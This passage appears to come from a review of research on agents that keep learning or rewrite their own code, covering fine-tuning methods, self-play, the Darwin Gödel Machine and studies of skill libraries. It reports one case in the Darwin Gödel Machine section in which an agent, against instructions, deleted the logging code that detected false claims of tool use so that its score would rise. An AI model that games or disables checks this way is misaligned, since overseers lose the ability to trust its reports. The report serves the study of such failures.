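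where N is the number of batches in a sample of general text and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. Search engines use the same idea, called TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish a document.

Suppose N is 1,000. A slot that accounts for 2% of the new batch's reads and appears in 9 general batches scores 0.02 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.09. A slot that accounts for 5% of the reads but appears in all 1,000 general batches scores 0.05 × ln(1,001/1,001), or 0. The second slot probably handles something general, such as grammar, so the method leaves it frozen. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment).

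Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score there fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned at least as much about the new facts with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

Some of that difference comes from the choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Sparse fine-tuning used plain gradient descent, while full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser. When all three used AdamW, sparse fine-tuning still forgot less, but the gap was smaller. When full fine-tuning and LoRA used gradient descent, they forgot less but also learned less.

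*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models and also found little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both experiments taught facts, which an agent could look up instead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope the method will extend to skills such as coding, where retrieving the right passage is harder.

### Models that write their own training data

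In the experiments so far, researchers decided what the model should train on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let the model decide. Their system, SEAL, reads some new material C and writes a "self-edit" E, which contains training examples and may also specify settings such as the learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the self-edit then produces new weights:

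θ′ = fine-tune(θ, E)

The updated model takes a test on the material, and its score determines the reward for writing that self-edit. RLAD similarly rewards hints that help a solver, but those hints go in the context instead of changing the weights. Zweiger and colleagues had the model write five self-edits for each factual passage, kept the one that led to the best score, and trained the model to write more like it.

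A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on short encyclopedia passages, either one at a time or 200 together, and then answered questions about them without access to the text. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's own notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
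| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The notes list implications of the passage. With one passage, the untrained model's notes raised the score about 6 points above that of the passage alone, and RL added another 7. With 200 passages, the notes added about 9 points and RL added about 3 more.

In another test, SEAL chose training settings for visual puzzles. After RL, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because they were known to be solvable with good settings.

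Zweiger and colleagues also tested for forgetting by updating the model on a series of passages and, after each update, testing it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually with more updates but never collapsed. This decline is expected because SEAL rewards a self-edit only for its effect on the current passage. They suggest penalizing self-edits that lower performance on earlier tasks.

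### Agents that train while in use

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so it needs an environment that developers can reset, but a deployed agent usually gets only one attempt. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns from single attempts. It saves each trajectory with its reward, trains a LoRA adapter in the background and loads the new weights while the agent keeps working.

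CLaaS reuses each trajectory in several updates, which gets more training out of scarce experience, but the trajectories become less on-policy as the model changes. To correct for this, the system compares each response's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that generated it, and limits the effect of responses for which the two differ greatly. With one of the RL methods, performance improved as the maximum trajectory age rose to 25 updates and became unstable beyond that.

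The test measured how well an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed an operator's several complex rules while another model, playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them and changed tactics as the agent improved. The agent trained on 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20, and the researchers tested it on all five blocks after it finished each block. To measure forgetting, they took each of the first four blocks, subtracted its final score from its best score since the agent had trained on it, and averaged the four differences. The table gives success rates in per cent and forgetting in percentage points.

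| Method | Blocks not yet seen | Forgetting | All blocks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

SDPO learns from text feedback as well as scores, which probably helps explain its lead. The agent did slightly worse with earlier examples in its context than with no learning. But these were raw examples, and the systems in the last section did better with distilled lessons, so the experiment doesn't compare weight updates with the best kind of stored text. It also measures forgetting only within one type of task. An agent that has learned to resist manipulation might have become worse at coding, or started refusing reasonable requests, without affecting these scores.

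*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen et al., 2026) combines weight updates with a skill library. When the agent fails, a language model writes new skills that take effect immediately. The system runs RL updates later, when the user is away. It infers this from a sleep schedule, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a calendar meeting. Whenever the library changes, the system discards trajectories collected under the old version. Otherwise, training would penalise the model for mistakes that a new skill had already corrected.

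The benchmark simulates 44 working days of file editing and related tasks in two parts, with 934 questions. The table shows the percentage of file tasks that passed every automatic check.

| Model and method | Part I (30 days) | Part II (14 days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no learning | 14.7 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2, skills | 17.1 | 67.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5, no learning | 2.0 | 18.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills | 2.0 | 33.8 |
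| Kimi-K2.5, skills and RL | 16.5 | 51.9 |

One task on day 18 required a log entry with four fields. Kimi-K2.5 had a skill that specified the date format, but it left out the list of changes. After RL, it included all four fields. The files in Part I had to meet many connected requirements, and knowing the rules was not enough to meet them all. The written skills helped much more in Part II, where most failures came from breaking a rule.

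Xia and colleagues did not test RL without skills, so the table doesn't show whether the library still mattered after training. The main results also do not include a separate test of old abilities. However, Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell slightly after RL, while its file editing improved. Xia and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards carrying out file operations.

A more modular option is to store each lesson as its own small addition to the weights. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent trained such additions from its mistakes on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants, and kept at most three at a time. In a separate test, the agent used additions learned from a related category to solve three of the six workflow tasks it had failed. Six tasks are too few to estimate reliably how often lessons transfer.

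### Training without resets, and training during "sleep"

Most RL resets the environment after each task, but a working agent inherits its own old files, messages and mistakes. Romain Froger and colleagues (2026) tested agents on sequential versions of GAIA2, a benchmark for assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, without resetting the environment between tasks. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable as context, files and errors accumulated.

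Froger and colleagues then trained agents with RL on whole sequences, so that an early action could affect the reward for later tasks. With ordinary RL, an agent that leaves a repository broken may still get full reward for the task it has just finished, but RL over the sequence can penalise it when the next task fails. Voss reports that this made agents more reliable and that the improvement carried over to other kinds of task without further training, but gives no scores and mentions no test of older skills.

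Robots face the same problem when they knock over something they will need later. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, compares several ways to handle it. One is to also train the robot to put objects back, which removes the need for an outside reset but uses some of its practice time.

An agent could collect experience in its context and move it into the weights during a separate "sleep" phase, instead of training after every task. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) does this by on-policy self-distillation, so that the model can later work without the context it learned from. Its model, Hope, outperformed learning from context alone on every long-context task in the comparison. The retention test compared learning to translate new languages in succession with learning a single language. These experiments tested only the transfer of memories into the weights, not the part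 of the method in which the model also improves itself during sleep.

*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a related design by Lee and colleagues (2026), in which the model processes its context several more times before clearing it and stores the result in "fast weights", which change while the model runs. Longer periods of this "sleep" improved recall and reasoning about the deleted text, but the tasks were artificial and designed specifically to test those abilities.

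### Whether agents need weight updates

Researchers disagree about whether agents have to change their weights to keep learning. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, who work on reinforcement learning, say agents do, and that continual backpropagation can cure forgetting. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with persistent memory, argues that agents should instead learn by updating stored text, which it considers cheaper, more private and easier for people to oversee.

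Continual backpropagation addresses a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn. Many networks contain units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the error, so training can't revive it. As such units accumulate, the network has less capacity for new tasks. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 image-classification tasks in turn, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last.

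Continual backpropagation regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random weights. This restores the ability to learn, but it protects old skills only if the measure of usefulness gives high scores to the units they need. A unit needed only for a task the agent hasn't seen lately can look useless. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews trials of methods including continual backpropagation in a simulated world built for never-ending learning. It concludes that the trials mainly show how difficult the problem is. None of the methods demonstrated stable learning or lasting memory. The language-model experiments above did not use continual backpropagation, and sequences of three skills or five blocks are probably too short for loss of plasticity to appear.

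The broader claim that agents need weight updates has better support. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. GEPA, which rewrites the instructions, improved quickly on the financial questions but lost almost all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE, which uses an itemised playbook, was somewhat more stable but also got worse after that stage. Only a version of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

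The harness could avoid part of the loss from GEPA, though, by saving the financial instructions and reloading them when needed. The ranking also changed with the task. When the model had to learn facts that changed in Wikipedia from one month to the next, self-distillation was slow to replace the old facts, and RL adapted best. When an agent's own actions changed the environment, both ACE and supervised fine-tuning beat the untrained model at every sequence length.

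Stored text works well for facts. The self-distilled model answered 89% of the direct disaster questions perfectly, and the untrained model answered 91% when given the right article. The case for weight updates is strongest when an agent knows a rule but applies it unreliably, as Kimi-K2.5 did on MetaClaw's file tasks.

Letta's argument about cost holds when lessons change often or apply to few tasks. One round of SEAL's training needed 750 trial updates and took about six hours on two high-end processors, while writing a note takes one model call. But the agent has to read its notes on every task, whereas a trained habit adds nothing to the context. A LoRA addition works only with the model it was trained on, while notes can remain useful after the model that wrote them is replaced. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, notes helped whichever of the two models received them.

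None of these experiments tests whether private information leaks. Information is clearly easier to delete from text than from weights, because an engineer can remove a customer's details from a file. Lin and colleagues found that each fact in their memory layer was typically spread over 100 to 500 slots. Stored text still isn't private by default, since an agent that runs on a commercial model sends its notes to the provider whenever it uses them. Keeping a separate set of added weights for each customer would at least prevent one customer's data from affecting another's agent.

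Lessons stored as text are easier to oversee because people can read them. One MetaClaw skill was an instruction to back up a file before changing it, which anyone can understand and edit. The shift away from multiple-choice accuracy was visible only in test scores. But reading a lesson doesn't reveal its effects. Mitra and Saluja found that sensible advice to ask for confirmation did harm in some situations. Weight changes are easier to undo when they are kept separate from the original weights, as in CLaaS, because the operator can remove them.

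## Experiments in which agents set their own tasks or rewrite their own code

SEAL's model wrote its own training examples, but researchers still chose the passages and test questions and wrote the software around the model. That software did not change during the experiment. Other researchers have tried to hand over these jobs too. In self-play, a model invents the tasks it trains on, while in harness evolution an agent edits its own code and its weights stay fixed.

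### A model that invents its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in two roles. As the proposer it writes programming exercises, and as the solver it attempts them. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program squares a number, the input is 3 and the output is 9. There are three types of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
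- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. Both 3 and −3 count, because Python runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
- In induction, the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests it on pairs the solver hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, a round of training works as follows:

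1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier exercises and writes a new program and input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system keeps the exercise only if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output both times. That output becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the exercise, and Python checks the result.
4. RL updates the shared weights, using the rewards from both roles.

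For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The researchers supplied only one program, which returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Since Python provides the answers, the limit on self-judged training doesn't apply here.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses points for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on s, the solver's success rate over several attempts:

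r = 0 if s is 0 or 1; otherwise r = 1 − s

Success rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore earn rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0. The highest rewards go to exercises that the solver hardly ever gets right, since one success in eight attempts earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty.

Chance softens this preference. If the solver has probability p of success on each of eight attempts, the proposer earns on average

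(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

because it gets nothing when all eight attempts fail. This comes to 0.29 for p = 0.05, 0.65 for p = 0.26 and 0.50 for p = 0.5. The most rewarding exercise is thus one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With more attempts, the optimum would shift towards harder exercises.

### What self-play achieved

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Self-play raised its average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had trained only on code. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which had used 57,000 such problems.

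The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.8% after self-play, almost the same as Alibaba's instruction-tuned version (46.7%). So at this size, self-play could replace human-written exercises, but it didn't improve the model much beyond what they achieve.

Training the proposer made little difference. When the researchers trained only the solver and let an untrained proposer write the exercises, the ordinary model still improved from 39.8% to 45.4%, about four-fifths of the full gain. Variety in the exercises mattered more, since the model reached only 43.3% when it trained on deduction exercises alone.

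Larger models gained more. The overall average score rose by 5.7 points for the coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training exercises, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving.

### Whether the gains continue

Later systems extended self-play to other kinds of task. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several: R-Zero generates mathematics questions, Agent0 adds tool use, and SPICE writes questions and reference answers from documents. R-Zero can't run a program to find the right answer, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that use a search engine, and its 3-billion-parameter agents matched the overall performance of an agent trained on human-written questions.

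Progress in these systems often stops early. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that R-Zero and Dr. Zero peaked early and then declined. In their own runs of the Absolute Zero design, they estimated how much a model could learn from each round's exercises. They measured how much less surprising each token was after training than when the model first saw it, and summed these differences over all the training text. A token whose probability rises from 1/8 (3 bits of surprise) to 1/2 (1 bit) adds 2 bits to the total.

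The total fluctuated widely, whereas it would have risen if the exercises had kept getting richer. Meanwhile, the solver got worse and the exercises fell into a few patterns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is recent and that few researchers have tested it. They conclude that a model can keep improving only if it receives information from outside itself and its capacity grows along with its exercises.

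*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of such failures by switching off parts of the loop. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the output of programs, with and without the filter that admits only programs with a repeatable output. The solver's reward depended either on whether its answer matched Python's output or on the share of its own 16 answers that agreed with each other. The model got 14% right before training, and the table shows its accuracy afterward.

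| Solver's reward | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Python's verdict | 71% | 0.2% |
| Agreement among its own answers | 67% | 0.2% |

Without the filter, the exercises included programs whose output changes from run to run, so even grading answers with Python gave the solver no useful feedback. Under the agreement reward, the model learned to repeat one answer whether or not it was right, which earned the maximum reward and left nothing further to learn. In a small artificial language where every expression has exactly one value, only the runs with the agreement reward collapsed.

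The collapse was also hard to predict. Accuracy fell only from 67% to 65% when the filter let through 20% of the bad programs, but it fell to 0.4% when the filter let through 40%. There was an earlier warning sign in the training data, where the solver's reward began to diverge from its true accuracy when the filter let through just 5%.

The filter prevented collapse, but the model still reached a plateau. When Python execution determined the reward, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, improved slowly until about step 440 by reusing old exercises, and then stopped improving. Late in one filtered run, fewer than 1% of new proposals were usable. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. Models may also tend towards repetition without outside input. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that long conversations between copies of a model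 drift into the same states whatever the topic.

More recent work has delayed the plateau. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) reports improvement through at least ten rounds, whereas the comparison methods got worse after two. J-Zero adds a judge for tasks that have no checkable answer, and trains it on pairs of answers ranked by how the model wrote them. For example, an answer the solver built from smaller parts should be better than one it wrote in a single pass. Early decline therefore isn't inevitable, though ten rounds is still few for an agent meant to learn indefinitely.

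### An archive of agents that edit themselves

Nobody can supply the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs when the agent is a realistic one, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
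2. Have the parent read the records of its own test attempts and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Parent selection favours agents with high scores and few children. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children has a weight of 0.10, while an agent that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.30. Every agent keeps some chance of selection, so a weak agent can still have strong descendants.

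After 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, but the agents improved their tools, for instance so that they could replace single passages of a file instead of the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

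Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which mattered. When the original agent wrote all the edits, instead of agents that had become better at coding, progress was good at first but soon tapered off. Without the archive, each new agent replaced the last, and one bad edit held back every agent after it. The archive helped the full system because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

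The evolved agent also outperformed the original when both used other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, close to the 30.7% that the agent evolved on Polyglot achieved on the full benchmark. But the Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, a small improvement on the 20.0% baseline. Fixing bugs in a large codebase evidently led to more general improvements than writing short programs in a single file.

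In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool, which they sometimes did. The check for false claims relied on markers that the software wrote into the log whenever an agent used a tool. One agent scored highly by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect false claims, so the score improved without any reduction in them.

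### When the same test picks the winner and grades it

Scores on the tasks used to select an agent can overstate its improvement, even if no agent games them. The Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it and 30.7% on the full benchmark, most of which it had never seen. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks weren't easier overall. The improvement was 16.5 points on the full benchmark, compared with 24 on the 50 tasks.

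Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose ten agents each have a true success rate of 30%. On 50 tasks, their scores will typically differ from 30% by about 6.5 points, and the best of the ten will on average score about 40%. If a developer keeps that agent and reports its score, it will appear about 10 points better than it is.

This is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how far a test overstates the winner's lead over the average candidate:

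overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.03 for four). With four candidates, if σ is 10 points and h² is 0.2, the winner seems 10.3 points better than the average candidate but is really 2.1 points better. The formula assumes a fresh test each time, but most systems reuse the same test for many rounds, so the error can build up.

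Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores when Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection test. A separate set of 600 questions, not used for selection, gave a much better estimate of true accuracy. When the selection test had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the separate set. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

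Reported gains were most misleading when there was little left to improve. Starting from instructions that already worked well, the newer Qwen3.5-4B had reported gains of 12.5 points on classifying questions and 14.1 points on classifying bank customers' messages, but its held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The instruction-rewriting method GEPA had the same problem with 16 questions. Its selection score on customer messages rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

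A small held-out test can correct the reported gain. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, and it used a tenth as much compute as the search. The remaining error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting an improvement of a few points takes several hundred questions. The questions must also stay out of the search, because using them to choose the next version would bias the result again.

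A held-out test doesn't improve the search. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, and none reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Using larger tests to select changes led to better instructions on one task but not on school mathematics. These experiments involved only instructions, and the effect may be larger for agents, whose results also vary between attempts.

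### Better agents for one benchmark

Even a real gain on held-out questions may come from trying many versions of the harness rather than from learning that carries over to new kinds of task. This search uses far more computation than a single attempt by the original agent, so a fair comparison would give the original agent the same computation budget.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports that they found evolving the harness gained little on held-out tasks and did no better than running the agent more times. However, it beat a search method on long games.

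*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text classification, research questions and AppWorld. Optimised harnesses raised first-attempt success rates, but their advantage shrank when agents could try each task 64 or 128 times. This suggests that the harness mostly made agents more reliable at tasks they could already solve occasionally, rather than giving them new abilities. That reliability is still useful when a job allows only one attempt.

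In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA produced strong early gains for an agent on a first group of Terminal-Bench tasks, but transfer to a second group of new tasks was weak or negative.

By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning agents learned something general, since they improved on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. But those tests measured the performance of the finished agents, not whether the system had become better at improving agents.

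### Editing the procedure that proposes the edits

Several systems from 2026 change parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that its agents couldn't edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) gives the agent more evidence before each edit, such as attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the archive. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, because agents can exhaust or game a fixed test. To stop the standard from drifting, it accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against known correct results.

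*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure editable. In the original system, a fixed, hand-written step turned test results into instructions for what the agent should work on. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the code of both. Changing the meta agent affects how the system makes all its later changes, so a helpful change meets the definition of recursive self-improvement. The tests and the method for choosing parent agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

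The system evolved agents for two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The robot's task was to walk forward during training and to raise its body as high as possible during testing. The table shows median test scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
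|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than either of its reduced versions, so both the editable meta agent and the archive seem to matter. Its lead over the hand-adapted system could be due to chance. The zeros for paper decisions are misleading because the starting agent didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise from 0 to 0.71 came from fixing the format.

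Over many rounds, the meta agents wrote a tool for tracking scores and a file of notes for their own use. In one note, they recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. The system had in effect created the kind of notebook that developers built by hand for the agents described earlier.

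Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an improvement procedure learned on these tasks would help with the unrelated task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, and allowed 50 rounds of edits with the meta agent frozen.

| Transferred from the earlier jobs | Grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
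| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, but meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no improvement on the new task. This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn how to improve agents in one domain and apply what it learned in another.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the starting score of zero was again a formatting failure, and a meta agent that has already repaired this fault has an obvious advantage over one that hasn't. The earlier experience made improvement faster, but the advantage faded with time. When the researchers allowed 200 rounds and let the meta agent keep changing, systems with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

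Starting with a grader that already works avoids the formatting problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent a grader designed by people, and after 200 rounds the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. This 4-point gain is a more realistic guide to what such a procedure can add to a competent agent than the jump from 0 to 0.62.

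## Ablation studies of whether stored knowledge causes the gain

Most of the agents described so far improved while storing something, such as notes, functions or new versions of their own code. Ablation studies test whether the stored material caused the improvement by removing it or replacing it with something irrelevant. If the score stays up, something else caused the improvement. For example, the instruction to consult a notebook may make the agent more careful.

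Removing an agent's notes also frees the compute it used to write and read them. A fair test therefore lets the agent without notes use the same amount of compute in another way, such as on extra attempts. An agent that solves a task in 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in three independent attempts 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), without learning anything.

| Other cause of a rising score | Test that would expose it |
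|---|---|
| Extra attempts | Give the agent without stored knowledge the same budget |
| Self-correction within a task | Let the agent retry and revise, but clear its library between tasks |
| A longer prompt | Replace the stored text with irrelevant text of the same length |
| Leaked answers | Test on tasks that contributed nothing to the library |
| Easier later tasks | Run an agent without a library on the same tasks |

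### Libraries that agents hardly reused

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell et al., 2024) examined two systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy from growing libraries. LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs that the program Isabelle can check. One part of the system attempts the problems, while another proves and rewrites lemmas, small results that later proofs can use. TroVE answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs and stores helper functions along the way.

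The researchers first looked for direct reuse, in which an agent copies or calls a stored item unchanged. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Of these, 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its successful attempts, and one appeared word for word in two proofs. When the researchers searched by name, which would also catch lemmas the model had edited, they found six that appeared in two proofs and none that appeared in three. TroVE finished with 15 learned functions and reused two of them, `is_prime` and `is_perfect_square`, with three successful reuses in 3,201 questions.

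A library might still help through indirect reuse, in which the agent adapts a stored item or learns from it as an example. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues disabled the libraries. TroVE normally writes 15 programs for each question. Five ignore the library, five create a new function and five import a stored one. TroVE then gives the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The researchers replaced the five importing attempts with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. The full system did slightly better only in geometry, where its library held nothing but import statements for existing Python packages. TroVE's advantage over simpler methods therefore probably came from voting among 15 varied programs.

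In an ablation of LEGO-Prover, each problem had its own database. The system could still retry failed lemmas within a problem, but it could not carry anything from one problem to another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the full system. This is weaker evidence, because the test had only 12 problems and two runs, and a library has little chance to be useful with so few problems.

The researchers also suspect that the questions TroVE answered offered few opportunities for reuse. The questions vary widely, and Python's standard packages already contain most of what they have in common.

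### The same prover at equal cost

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested LEGO-Prover again with three newer OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini, which ran on the full set of test problems, produced 189 successful proofs over three runs. In 13 of them, it copied a lemma from its prompt word for word, so it could use the library. But no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof, whichever model the system used.

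The researchers looked for indirect reuse by measuring how much of each lemma appeared in a proof. If a proof contains 8 of a lemma's 10 words and symbols in the right order, the overlap is 80%. Some overlap is inevitable when one model writes both the lemmas and the proofs, so they compared lemmas the model had seen in its prompt with unseen lemmas from the same library. The lemmas it had seen overlapped more with individual proofs, which suggests that the model adapted some of them. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that overlapped with at least two proofs, evidently because the lemmas were too specific to help with a second problem.

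They then compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model for a proof and keeps no library. A LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with the GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, a reasoning model. With GPT-4o-mini, 100 Draft-Sketch-Prove attempts cost about the same as 17 LEGO-Prover attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

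| Model (share of test problems) | Simple method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (all) | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o (20%) | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini (10%) | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover does better than the simple method at an equal number of attempts, but not at equal cost. A library might need more than a few attempts to become useful, so the researchers also gave the simple method a larger budget. The simple method matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout, although the comparison with o3-mini was too expensive to complete. The researchers knew of no earlier study of such libraries that had controlled for computation.

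### Skills written by people and by agents

An agent may fail to benefit from a library because it can't use skills or because its skills are poor. Human-written skills help to separate these explanations. SkillsBench (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 87 practical tasks, with and without instructions that people wrote for each task. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, reports that these instructions raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. It also reports that in the three combinations tested with skills the agent had written for itself, the agent did worse with those skills than with none. Agents can evidently use good instructions, but these agents couldn't write them. The benchmark supplies the right skills for each task, so it doesn't test whether an agent could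 find them in a large library.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on 75 SkillsBench tasks. Its agent, MUSE, writes a skill after a task, tests any code where it can, and keeps notes on how well the skill works. The paper compares MUSE with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 so that only the harness differed. The table shows average scores in per cent.

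| Agent and tasks | No skills | Human-written skills | Its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, all 75 tasks | 44.8 | 57.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Code, all 75 tasks | 42.4 | 56.2 | 44.3 |
| MUSE, all 75 tasks | 47.0 | 59.7 | 53.4 |
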